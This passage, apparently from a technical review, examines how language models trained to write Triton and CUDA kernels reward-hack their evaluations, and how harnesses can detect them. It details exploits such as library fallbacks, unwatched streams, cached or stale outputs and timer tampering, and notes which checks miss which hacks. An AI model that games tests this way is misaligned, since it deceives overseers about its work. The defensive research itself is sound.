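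Both groups trained their models on Triton, so their results provide little evidence of how well a judge finds a fallback in C++. The examples in Woo and colleagues' prompt are all Python names, such as torch.matmul and torch.nn.Linear. A prompt for inline CUDA would also have to include at::matmul and the cuBLAS routines, and specify which of them the task permits. The closest evidence for CUDA is the drop in blatant hacks under Li and colleagues' rubric reward, but that drop reflects the whole reward and doesn't measure the judge's accuracy.

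The imprecision that Liu and colleagues object to in such judges matters most when the model's honest kernels are weak. Suppose 30 per cent of honest attempts pass the output tests and run at half PyTorch's speed. Under the basic reward from *DR. KERNEL*, an honest attempt earns 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 on average. If the judge wrongly rejects one in ten correct kernels, this falls to about 0.41. A copy of the reference earns 2 whenever the judge misses it, so copying earns a higher average reward if the judge misses more than about 20 per cent of copies.

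Even a lower miss rate can be a problem, because training tries the same hack many times. If the judge misses 5 per cent of fallbacks and all 16 attempts at a task are fallbacks, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56 per cent, assuming the errors are independent. The learning rule then strongly reinforces that attempt. If the judge missed it because of a feature of the code, such as a misleading comment, training will make that feature more common. Removing comments in both languages before the judge reads the code would prevent them from misleading it.

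There is little published evidence on false alarms. One example is the blog post *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish*, which describes a Triton attempt at a public challenge from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Participants write a fast prefix sum (a running total over an array), and Claude looks for reward hacking. The post claims that this detector produces false positives, but one participant's account can't give a rate. Measuring the rate would require a set of expert-labelled submissions in both CUDA and Triton, including known hacks and honest kernels that look unusual.

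*We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* (2026) combines a judge with fixed rules in live kernel competitions. Experts write the first rules, a language model with access to tools searches for further hacks, and its high-confidence findings become new rules. These rules take little compute, are easy for a person to inspect, and produce the same result every time. But they are still fixed patterns, so a rule derived from a Python fallback would need a separate version for C++.

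### The running example under each check

The table below assumes a rule that bans all library computation. The first column of verdicts applies the word list of Baronio and colleagues literally, with the exceptions in their prompt. The syntax-tree column bans matrix products and ReLU in forward, as a hard list would, but does so for both languages. The C++ column uses permitted names and methods and a ban on vendor libraries. The judge's verdicts are those that a strict prompt should produce, though a real judge may not always reach them.

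| Submission | Word list | Python syntax tree | Reachability | C++ names | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triton: own fused kernel | Accept | Accept | Accept | No C++ | Accept |
| Triton: copy of the reference, no kernel | Accept | Reject | Reject | No C++ | Reject |
| Triton: copy of the reference, unused kernel | Accept | Reject | Reject | No C++ | Reject |
| Triton: torch.matmul, own ReLU kernel | Accept | Reject | Accept | No C++ | Reject |
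| CUDA: own fused kernel | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| CUDA: own kernel, try/except fallback to PyTorch | Reject | Reject | Accept | Accept | Depends on the prompt |
| CUDA: torch.matmul in Python, own ReLU kernel | Accept | Reject | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| CUDA: at::matmul in C++, own ReLU kernel | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| CUDA: cuBLAS in C++, own ReLU kernel | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject | Reject |

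## Checking which operations run

A runtime check observes or restricts a submission while it runs. Unlike the reachability search, it can show which branch the program took. In the "ghost optimization" and in CUDA-L1's batched matrix product, for example, a record of the executed operations would show whether PyTorch or the custom kernel did the computation. The result applies only to the inputs and settings of that run, because the program may take a different branch under others.

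A harness can observe a library call at the Python function, at PyTorch's dispatcher or on the GPU. A check at a lower level covers more calls but reveals less about the code that made them.

### Python functions

Dai and colleagues use a guard at the Python level. While the submission runs, a context manager (a Python construct that changes a setting for one block of code) forbids calls to torch.nn.functional, the namespace that contains the function versions of PyTorch's layers. The guard also covers ready-made layers such as torch.nn.Linear and torch.nn.Conv2d, because they call these functions internally.

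The guard is much narrower than the written rules in SKILL.md. A guard on torch.nn.functional alone would let through a copy of the running example's reference, as would the word list of Baronio and colleagues. It would also let through an inline CUDA submission that calls at::matmul, because a call from C++ to ATen never enters the Python function.

The guard, as Dai and colleagues describe it, can't ensure that all performance gains come from the generated kernels, although they write that it does. They don't report how many calls it stopped or include a training run without it, so its effect on their model is unknown.

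PyTorch's TorchFunctionMode is a more general tool for the same level. A harness enters the mode with a `with` statement and supplies a handler, which PyTorch runs in place of each PyTorch function that the submission calls from Python. The handler receives the function and its arguments, and can log the call, refuse it or pass it on. According to PyTorch's documentation on extending the library, this covers the Python interface and the tensor methods, so it also covers `A @ B`. PyTorch provides a list of the few functions that can't be overridden.

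For Triton submissions, this mode covers nearly all of the ways to hand work back to PyTorch, because all of the model's host code is Python. It covers less for inline CUDA because, according to the documentation, the mechanism does not extend to the parts of PyTorch written in C++. When `forward` calls `ext.matmul_relu(A, B)`, the handler doesn't run, because `matmul_relu` isn't a PyTorch function. It also doesn't run for the `at::matmul` inside `matmul_relu`, because that call is made from C++.

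Whichever tool a harness uses, it should record forbidden calls and reject the submission afterwards instead of relying on an exception to stop them. Models often write try/except blocks, and one around the forbidden call could catch the guard's exception.

### The dispatcher

C++ calls evade checks on Python functions, but a check written in Python can still catch them at the dispatcher. TorchDispatchMode lets the dispatcher run a Python handler for each operator, even if the call started in C++.

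The mode works through the dispatch keys described earlier. One of them, called Python, ranks below autograd and just above the code for the hardware. When a harness enters the mode, PyTorch adds this key to the thread's included list. From then on, every operator call on that thread reaches the handler shortly before it would reach the GPU code, wherever the call came from.

In an example from PyTorch's documentation, a short function creates ten random numbers, doubles them, adds them up and calls backward() to compute gradients. TorchFunctionMode logs four calls, the last of which is backward. TorchDispatchMode logs eight, with no entry for backward but five for the operators that PyTorch's autograd engine ran to compute the gradients. The autograd engine is compiled C++, like an inline extension, so here the dispatcher's log includes operators called from C++ without going through a Python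 function.

The PyTorch developers' note *TorchDispatchMode for Debugging, Testing, and More* includes such a logger in a few lines. According to the note, a mode also captures functions that take no tensors as input, such as torch.randn and torch.ones. A version for checking submissions could look like this.

```python
from torch.utils._python_dispatch import TorchDispatchMode

class OperatorLog(TorchDispatchMode):
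    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.calls = []

    def __torch_dispatch__(self, func, types, args=(), kwargs=None):
        self.calls.append(str(func))          # for example "aten.mm.default"
        return func(*args, **(kwargs or {}))

log = OperatorLog()
with log:
    output = model_new(A, B)
forbidden = set(log.calls) - ALLOWED
```

PyTorch turns the mode off while its own handler runs, so the handler can execute the operator without triggering itself.

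In the running example, the log for an honest submission contains only `aten.empty_like.default`, which allocates the output, in both Triton and CUDA. If the model computes the product with `torch.matmul` in Python or `at::matmul` in C++, the log contains `aten.mm.default`. Checking the log against a short list of permitted operators therefore catches both versions of the mixed submission without parsing C++.

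The list has to use the dispatcher's names for operations. PyTorch turns matmul into mm at the autograd stage, before the handler runs, so a ban on matmul alone would miss the call. A ban on mm alone could also miss it if the harness runs submissions in PyTorch's inference mode, which skips the autograd stage and can pass matmul to the handler unchanged. A list of permitted names avoids both problems.

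The log also resolves some cases that are hard to judge from the source. For example, a call to the contiguous method is logged, as a clone operator, only if it copies the tensor. The handler also receives the tensors, so it can estimate from their shapes how much arithmetic an operator does. A project could use this estimate to permit the rescaling of weights in Dai and colleagues' ResNet example and still refuse operators that do more arithmetic.

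The dispatcher's log alone doesn't show which language a call came from, but a harness that runs both modes can compare their logs. A matrix product in both logs started in Python, and one only in the dispatcher's log started in compiled code. Counting C++ fallbacks separately from Python ones in this way would supply part of the evidence that the published audits of CUDA submissions lack.

The mode still has two limits. First, it applies to a single thread. Debian's *TorchDispatchModeTLS.cpp*, a copy of the PyTorch source file that manages these modes, declares their state thread_local, so each thread has its own. An extension function normally runs on the thread that called it, so the mode covers it. Work on threads that the submission starts itself isn't covered, but a kernel submission doesn't need extra threads, so a static check can forbid them. Second, the submission's C++ runs in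 the same process as PyTorch and could in principle change this state, so the mode records ordinary calls reliably but isn't a security barrier.

Both modes also miss direct calls to vendor library functions such as `cublasGemmEx`, because these aren't operator calls. The log for the cuBLAS version of the mixed submission therefore contains only `aten.empty_like.default`, the same as the log for a genuine kernel.

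### The GPU

Every kernel has to run on the GPU, so a profiler can list them all. PyTorch's profiler and NVIDIA's Nsight Systems both record each kernel's name, start time and duration, whatever language launched it. Li and colleagues use Nsight Systems on whole CUDA C++ programs. Their code-reviewing agent finds the kernel that takes the most GPU time, then uses Nsight Compute to see whether arithmetic or memory limits it. They use the results as advice for the next attempt, and have the language-model judge grade how many operators the model has replaced.

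In the running example, a trace of the honest submission in either language contains one kernel, matmul_relu_kernel. A trace of any mixed submission contains relu_kernel and a cuBLAS kernel. The trace is the same whether torch.matmul, at::matmul or cublasGemmEx computed the product.

To use the trace as a check, the harness has to tell library kernels from the submission's own, most obviously by name. ATen's kernels usually carry the C++ namespace at::native, and many cuBLAS kernels have "gemm" in their names. But a fixed list of names goes out of date, because NVIDIA chooses different kernels for different chips and matrix sizes, and the names change between versions.

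A trace of the reference gives a better list of kernels to look for. Li and colleagues already record such a trace at the start of each task to find out which kernels take the most time. If the reference's longest-running kernel reappears in the submission with about the same duration, the model is still using the library for that step. This check can still miss a library call that differs from the reference's, because cuBLAS may use another kernel when the call includes an epilogue or a different memory layout.

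The harness can also identify the kernels that the submission defines. For Triton, these are the functions with the `@triton.jit` decorator. For inline CUDA, the harness can use NVIDIA's tools to list the kernels in the library that `load_inline` builds. Any other kernel in the trace was defined elsewhere. A submission chooses the names of its own kernels, so the harness should reject any name that also appears in the reference's trace. This method would count CUTLASS kernels as the submission's own.

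The following table shows which calls each kind of check records.

| Operation | Guard on torch.nn.functional | TorchFunctionMode | TorchDispatchMode | GPU trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| torch.nn.functional.linear, from Python | Yes | Yes | Yes | Library kernel |
| torch.matmul, from Python | No | Yes | Yes, as mm | Library kernel |
| at::matmul, from C++ | No | No | Yes, as mm | Library kernel |
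| cublasGemmEx, from C++ | No | No | No | Library kernel |
| The model's own kernel | No | No | No | Own kernel |

If the harness prevents a Triton submission from building an extension, only the first two operations and the last can occur, and TorchFunctionMode is almost as good as the lower levels. For inline CUDA, only the GPU trace covers everything, though enforcing a rule that permits cuBLAS but forbids torch.matmul also requires the dispatcher's log.

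All of these tools slow the program down, so the harness should use them in a separate run and measure the speedup without them. Both runs should use the same inputs, shapes and mode, or the harness may inspect one branch of the code and time another.

### A record of Triton launches

Liu and colleagues built their runtime check into KernelGYM, the system that evaluates submissions during training. Python code handles each Triton kernel launch, so KernelGYM inserts a recorder there to track which Triton kernels run. It runs every submission in both training mode and evaluation mode, and treats one as incorrect if it "executes no Triton kernel in either mode".

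The rule's wording leaves unclear whether a submission must launch its kernel in both training and evaluation mode or in at least one. If one is enough, a submission can use PyTorch in training mode and its kernel in evaluation mode and still pass. If both are required, that submission fails, but so could a legitimate kernel for dropout, which has nothing to compute in evaluation mode. A harness avoids the problem by timing and checking the submission only in the mode the task specifies.

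To test the check, Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without it. The model had first learned from GPT-5's five-turn solutions to 8,000 tasks. In reinforcement learning, it made 16 attempts per task, with up to three turns each. The share of Level 2 kernels that were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch plateaued after about 50 steps without the check but kept rising with it.

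The evaluation applied the check to both models, so hacks count as failures in both curves. The unguarded model's training reward may therefore have kept rising during the plateau, through hacks that the evaluation didn't count. The reward scheme encourages such hacks because Liu and colleagues credit each turn with the rewards of all later turns, without a discount. A model that copies the reference in all three turns gets a total of 6 for the first turn, while one that fails twice and then writes the perfect fused kernel for the running example gets 2.14.

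The experiment is good evidence that this model needed some check against fallbacks. Liu and colleagues did not train a model with source reading or a judge for comparison, so the experiment is not evidence that recording launches works better than either.

### Kernels that torch.compile generates

A launch record can show a Triton kernel even when the model wrote none, because torch.compile also generates Triton kernels. A submission could pass the reference to torch.compile and return the result. In the running example, the compiled program would typically call cuBLAS for the product and run a generated Triton kernel for the ReLU.

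Liu and colleagues do not say whether their record separates these kernels from the submission's own. Whether it does depends on where the launches are recorded. torch.compile has its own code for launching kernels, so a recorder at the usual launch line, with the grid in square brackets, would probably miss them. A recorder closer to the GPU driver would include them.

The difference matters because torch.compile is hard to beat. On Level 2, 49.2 per cent of the kernels from Liu and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model were correct and at least as fast as plain PyTorch. When the baseline was the output of torch.compile, 23.5 per cent were at least as fast and 1.9 per cent were 1.2 times as fast. In most cases, calling torch.compile would have received a higher reward than the model's kernel.

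A harness can detect kernels that torch.compile generated by comparing each recorded launch with the submission's source. The object that `@triton.jit` creates keeps the source of its function, so the harness can ignore any launch whose function isn't in the submitted file. It can also reject files that mention torch.compile. Neither measure helps if the model reproduces compiler output from memory, as a model trained on KernelBook might, because the kernel is then in the file and the checker has to treat it as the model's own.

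### The same check for CUDA

Liu and colleagues claim that Triton makes execution-based safeguards easier, and this is true of a safeguard that records kernel launches. Every Triton launch passes through a small amount of Python code that PyTorch's ordinary operators and cuBLAS don't use, so an entry in the record is enough to prove that a Triton kernel ran.

CUDA has no such separate launch path. The triple angle brackets in an extension compile to a call into NVIDIA's runtime library, and PyTorch's own ATen kernels are launched the same way. A recorder placed at that call would collect launches from PyTorch, and perhaps from vendor libraries, and would have to separate them from the submission's. Liu and colleagues say that KernelGYM can also support CUDA and other kernel languages, but they describe the launch check only for Triton.

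An equivalent for inline CUDA would need several steps:

1. After load_inline has built the extension, the harness lists the GPU kernels in the resulting library.
2. It runs the submission once under a profiler, outside the timed runs, with TorchDispatchMode switched on.
3. It divides the kernels in the trace into those on the list and all others.
4. It rejects the submission if no kernel on the list ran, or if the trace or the dispatcher's log contains an operation that the task's rule forbids.

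This takes more engineering than a hook in one Python file, but it requires no new tools. It also covers more than the Triton record, because it reports library kernels as well as the submission's own. A Triton harness also needs a profiler or a mode to detect a call to torch.matmul alongside a real kernel.

Triton's advantage is even smaller for a check on what share of the work the model's kernels do. Liu and colleagues need the submission's total GPU time for their profiling reward. They get it from PyTorch's profiler, which would report it equally well for CUDA. The extra work for CUDA is mainly deciding which kernels the model wrote.

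### From one launch to a share of the GPU time

A requirement of one launch is easy to satisfy. Identity kernels, no-op kernels and kernels whose output goes unused all launch. So does the kernel in Liu and colleagues' example of lazy optimization, which accounts for 0.014 per cent of the submission's GPU time. (The caption of the same example gives the share as 0.0014, or 0.14 per cent, but the point stands at either value.)

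This is why they added the share of GPU time to the reward. At the minimum times on an H100, the share of the ReLU kernel in the mixed submission is

0.020 / (0.139 + 0.020) = 0.126, or about 13 per cent.

These are ideal times. If cuBLAS reached three quarters of the chip's limit, the product would take 0.185 ms and the share would fall to about 10 per cent.

The effect of the added term is easier to follow if the formula separates library work from the model's own. Let T_library be the GPU time that the submission spends in library kernels and T_generated the time in the model's kernels. If GPU time makes up the whole running time and the speedup stays below the cap of 3, the reward for a correct submission simplifies to

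R = 2 + (T_reference − T_library) / (T_library + T_generated)

The numerator is the part of the reference's time spent on work that no longer runs in a library, and the denominator is the submission's total time. The next table applies this ratio to the running example. The last column gives the chance that the sample passes the filter described earlier. This chance is zero for shares up to 30 per cent and one for shares of 40 per cent or more.

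| Correct submission | Share of GPU time in own kernels | Reward without the share | Reward with the share | Chance of keeping the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the reference plus an identity kernel | 11% | 1.89 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Library product, own ReLU kernel | 13% | 2.00 | 2.13 | 0 |
| Own fused kernel at half the reference's speed | 100% | 1.50 | 2.50 | 1 |
| Perfect fused kernel | 100% | 2.14 | 3.14 | 1 |

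Liu and colleagues argue that the speedup term keeps a model from raising its share with inefficient code, and the simplified formula mostly supports this claim. As long as the library part takes less time than the reference, a slower kernel increases the denominator and lowers the reward.

The identity kernel is an exception. If the library does everything that the reference did, the numerator is zero and the reward is exactly 2, however long the model's kernel runs. The term for the share exactly offsets the reward lost to the useless kernel's slowdown. Under the basic reward, the same submission would lose 0.11.

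The filter has a similar weakness because it depends on time, not useful work. A ReLU kernel that takes 0.093 ms instead of 0.020 ms has a share of 40 per cent, so the filter keeps every such sample. The slow kernel's reward is 2.09, only slightly below the 2.13 for the efficient version. A model could do this unintentionally, since beginners' kernels are often several times slower than the memory limit, and the filter would favour those over good ones.

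Measuring the library's part avoids this. 1 − T_library / T_reference is the fraction of the reference's GPU time that the submission has removed from library kernels. It is 0 for the copy with an identity kernel, 13 per cent for the mixed submission and 100 per cent for a fused kernel, and the speed of the model's own kernel doesn't affect it. However, it also counts savings the model makes with PyTorch alone, such as the diagonal-matrix shortcut, so a launch check is still necessary.

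The share-based reward and the filter made training steadier as well as producing more kernels above the 1.2 threshold. Liu and colleagues also tried replacing the gradual filter with a hard limit that kept every sample at or above 30 per cent and dropped the rest. This did worse than the gradual filter but better than training without either measure. They attribute the gap between the two filters to borderline samples, some of which are worth learning from.

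The effect of any fixed limit depends on the size of the task. The product's arithmetic grows with the cube of the matrix size, but the ReLU's memory traffic grows only with the square. At ideal speeds, the same mixed submission has a share of 13 per cent for 4096 by 4096 matrices, 22 per cent for 2048 and 37 per cent for 1024. The filter would drop every sample at the two larger sizes and keep about two in three at the smallest. At 1024, each kernel takes only one to two microseconds, so fixed overheads would also distort the measurement.

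The limit also has to account for the rule on library calls. Suppose a convolution takes 80 per cent of a task's time and the project requires cuDNN for convolutions, as Dai and colleagues do. If the submission speeds up only the remaining steps, its own kernels will account for at most 20 per cent of the time, and the filter would discard even the best possible result. Here the harness should exclude permitted library kernels from the total GPU time before calculating the share.

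## Protecting the timing and the test outputs

A submission can pass every check on library calls and still get a false reward if it returns an output it didn't compute or if part of its work goes untimed. Both can happen because the harness usually imports the submission into its own process, alongside the reference, the timer and the code that compares outputs.

Python lets any code in a process replace the functions of any module, including those that the harness uses to measure time. Triton and inline CUDA submissions are both Python files, so both can do this. An inline extension also loads a compiled library into that process, and its C++ code can read and write the process's memory and call the CUDA runtime, NVIDIA's library for managing GPU memory and kernel launches, without going through Python.

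Hacks of this kind don't need C++. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA benchmark that accepts both Triton and CUDA. While building its baselines, the researchers restricted their agents to PyTorch and standard Python packages, but still flagged 14.5 per cent of the agents' submissions for reward hacking.

### Work that the timer misses

A kernel launch returns before the kernel has finished, because the CPU only adds the kernel to a stream, a queue that the GPU runs in order. To time GPU work, a harness therefore adds markers called CUDA events to the stream, and the GPU records the time when it reaches each one. KernelBench's original timer placed one event before the call to the submission and one after it, both on the main stream. If the submission puts its work on a second stream, the GPU can reach the end event while that work is still running.

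In the early training of CUDA-L1, Li and colleagues found that 82 of 250 generated programs used extra streams in this way. They call the reported overall speedup of 18× entirely artificial. KernelBench's timer recorded the end event before it waited for all GPU work to finish, so the wait did not affect the measured time.

Li and colleagues solve this by making the main stream wait for all of the submission's streams before the harness records the end event. This requires a list of those streams. A harness can track the streams that Python code creates through PyTorch, but C++ code can create one by calling the CUDA runtime directly. Waiting for all work on the GPU to finish is simpler.

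```python
torch.cuda.synchronize()
start.record()
output = model_new(A, B)
torch.cuda.synchronize()      # waits for every stream on this GPU
end.record()
torch.cuda.synchronize()
elapsed = start.elapsed_time(end)
```

The extra wait adds a little CPU time to each measurement, so the harness should time the reference in the same way. The wait covers only work that the submission has already launched. A background thread could launch more afterwards, so Lin and colleagues also monitor the number of threads.

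The exploit doesn't depend on the kernel language. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) includes a Triton version in which the Python wrapper launches the real kernel on a side stream and returns immediately. The language only affects how easily a static check finds the second stream, which appears in the Python code for Triton but may appear only in the C++ string for CUDA. Lin and colleagues forbid extra streams altogether, accepting that some legitimate kernels then can't fully match a torch.compile baseline.

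Limiting the reward doesn't stop training from favouring a submission that evades the timer. If the timer records only 0.01 ms of the running example, the apparent speedup is about 16. Liu and colleagues cap the speedup at 3, but the submission still gets a reward of 4, compared with 2.14 for a perfect fused kernel. Li and colleagues clip each reward at 1.5 standard deviations from the group's average. If only one of 16 attempts succeeds, clipping lowers its score from 3.9 to 1.5, but training still reinforces that attempt.

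They also repeat suspicious measurements on a second GPU and accept a result if the two measurements differ by less than 10 per cent. This removes random timing errors, but a stream exploit still passes because it gives a similar false time on both GPUs.

Some submissions do the work once and skip it in the timed runs. Lin and colleagues report one that used a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of GPU operations that a program can replay. The recording pass computed the correct output, but the replays in the timing loop did no work. Other submissions saved their first result and returned it whenever an input had the same memory address. Lin and colleagues copy the inputs before each run and shift their addresses by 256 bytes, so an address no longer identifies a repeated input. A harness should also check at least one output from the timed runs, using inputs that the submission hasn't seen.

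Li and colleagues describe another variant, which GitHub users detected, in which the submission returns an object that looks like a tensor but does the multiplication only when the harness compares outputs. The harness can reject any output whose type is not exactly torch.Tensor. The trick relies on Python, so it is equally available in CUDA and Triton submissions.

Honest submissions differ by language in their first run, because Triton compiles a kernel when the program first calls it. Ke and colleagues run each program twice before timing it, and they compile CUDA extensions beforehand on separate CPU workers.

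### Outputs that the submission never computed

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab lists a hack in which the kernel does nothing and the output is still correct. The hack works because PyTorch keeps a deleted tensor's GPU memory and gives it to a later tensor of similar size. The function torch.empty_like doesn't clear this memory. If the harness has just run the reference and released its output, the submission's new output tensor can occupy the same memory and already contain the right answer.

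Output tensors can contain old values from uninitialized memory in either language. In the running example, the honest Triton submission allocates its output with torch.empty_like in Python, and the CUDA submission does the same in C++. The error can also happen by accident. If a kernel launches too few instances and leaves the last rows unwritten, those rows keep the old values and the harness rewards the faulty kernel.

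*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), a study of agents that write CUDA for KernelBench, prevents this by keeping the reference output in memory until the comparison is done, so PyTorch can't reuse that memory for the submission. But this protects only the final output. In the running example, the reference also creates and releases the matrix product that the ReLU takes as input, and that tensor is the same size as the output. The harness should therefore overwrite released memory too.

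```python
expected = model(A.clone(), B.clone())        # stays in memory
filler = [torch.full_like(expected, float("nan")) for _ in range(8)]
del filler                                    # released blocks now hold NaN
output = model_new(A.clone(), B.clone())
```

Filling the released memory with NaN, the floating-point value for "not a number", is better than filling it with zeros. About half the correct entries in the running example are zero, so an unwritten output in zeroed memory would be about half correct. An entry that still holds NaN always fails the comparison. There must be enough filler tensors to cover the blocks that the reference released, and a larger network would need more of them, in several sizes.

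Alternatively, the harness can run the submission before computing the reference output. It then has to give the reference its own copy of the inputs, or a submission that changes its inputs could change the expected answer.

Neither method helps if the correct output is zero or too close to zero for the test to distinguish, because a kernel that returns zeros will then pass. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* excludes three Level 2 tasks for this reason.

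### What separate files and processes protect

Dai and colleagues use file permissions to stop their agent, which works in a shell, from editing the scripts that test and time its code. These permissions protect only the files on disk. When a script imports the submission, the submission's code can still change the script's functions in memory.

Liu and colleagues' KernelGYM starts a new subprocess for every evaluation, mainly to contain crashes. An illegal memory access can make CUDA unusable in that process from then on. Using a new subprocess also stops a submission from leaving altered functions or settings behind for the next one. But the test and the timer run in the same subprocess as the submission, so the submission can still interfere with its own evaluation.

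Lin and colleagues prepare the reference's outputs and running times separately, so a submission can't slow down the reference to make itself look faster. The candidates in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* tried to change PyTorch's settings for matrix precision, which apply to the whole process. The harness restores these settings before timing the reference and rejects submissions that make forbidden changes. Lin and colleagues' solution workers still receive the reference outputs, so the comparison may run in the same process as the submission.

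Lin and colleagues compare the memory addresses of important timing functions before and after the run to detect tampering with the timer. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend chips, likewise rejects runs whose timing or profiling functions are no longer trustworthy. An address check works well against Python code that replaces a function, but less well against compiled code, which could alter the function itself or the data the check relies on.

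*RealisticTritonBench* keeps the timer out of the submission's process. Its 31 tasks come from accepted code changes to PyTorch and to two systems for running language models, vLLM and SGLang. The harness inserts the generated kernel into the original software, and a separate client measures the time from sending a request to receiving the model's response. Another process tests the accuracy of the model's answers. If the kernel hides work on another stream, either the client still waits for that work or the model continues with incomplete results and gives wrong answers.

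Huang and colleagues argue that this design neutralises timing and environment exploits, but they don't report testing it against a set of known hacks. The measurement is less sensitive to the kernel's speed. If a kernel takes 5 per cent of the response time, doubling its speed makes the whole response only about 2.6 per cent faster. Their measurements vary by about 1 per cent between runs, and a task counts as successful if the speed is at least 0.98 times the original on both latency measures. This measurement suits a benchmark of practical value, but it would give a weak reward for training on single kernels.

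For single kernels, copying the output to another process can take longer than computing it. In the running example, the output is 34 MB, and moving it to the CPU takes roughly a millisecond, several times as long as computing the product. A harness could keep the precise timer in the submission's process and check it against a clock in a separate process. If 1,000 runs take 160 ms by the outside clock, or 0.16 ms each, a reported time of 0.01 ms per run can't be right. The separate process should also hold the expected outputs and compare the submission's outputs with them.

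This separation matters most when a submission may contain C++. With Triton alone, tampering has to start in Python code. A static check can look for it there, and checks inside the process catch the common forms. The harness still has to block other ways of loading native code. Lin and colleagues found submissions that carried precompiled machine code as encoded text and loaded it at run time. In an inline extension, native code is a normal part of the submission and shares memory with every check in the process. Lin and colleagues' published list of exploits includes replaced Python timing functions but no compiled code that altered the harness's memory, so separation is justified more by what C++ can do than by observed attacks. For both languages, the harness has to clear output memory and wait for the whole GPU.

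### The hardware-limit test

A harness can also reject some false timings without knowing how the submission produced them. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab compares each reported time with the minimum that the hardware allows:

T_min = max(operations / peak arithmetic rate, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

For the matrix product in the running example, this is the 0.138 ms calculated earlier. An H100 running at its peak rate needs that long for the 137 billion operations, so a program that does all of them can't finish sooner.

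The following table applies the test to some illustrative times. The library times assume that cuBLAS reaches three quarters of the chip's peak rate.

| Submission | Reported time | Implied share of peak rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All work on an unwatched stream | 0.010 ms | About 1,400% | Impossible |
| Slow kernel, with 1.0 of its 1.2 ms hidden | 0.200 ms | 69% | Passes |
| torch.matmul and torch.relu | 0.205 ms | 68% | Passes |
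| cuBLASLt with ReLU epilogue | 0.185 ms | 75% | Passes |
| Perfect fused kernel | 0.139 ms | 100% | Passes, but needs inspection |

The lab recommends inspecting results close to the limit because real kernels rarely use the hardware perfectly. The limit is also a better cap on the reward than a fixed number. If the reference takes 0.205 ms, no kernel that does the full computation can be more than about 1.48 times as fast, so a harness could flag anything above that instead of accepting speedups of up to 3 times.

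The test needs large tasks. In KernelBench's original ReLU task, PyTorch took 0.013 ms, and the fixed overhead of launching a kernel could account for much of that. A kernel that did nothing might still take longer than the theoretical minimum and pass. The lab enlarged the task until PyTorch took 6.97 ms, which makes the launch overhead negligible and a false time much easier to recognise.

A time below the limit can be correct, because the submission may have found a way to do less work. For example, the shortcut for multiplying by a diagonal matrix runs faster than any full matrix product could. Lin and colleagues calculate their limits automatically from the reference's operations and tensor shapes, and treat a time below the limit as a reason to review both the submission and the limit. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* avoids many such cases by excluding eight Level 2 tasks in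 which algebra removes most of the computation.

The test can't detect a cuBLAS fallback, because the output is correct and the timing is real. The library does all the arithmetic in a time that the hardware allows. Detecting the fallback still requires the source checks, operator logs or GPU traces that show which code did the arithmetic.
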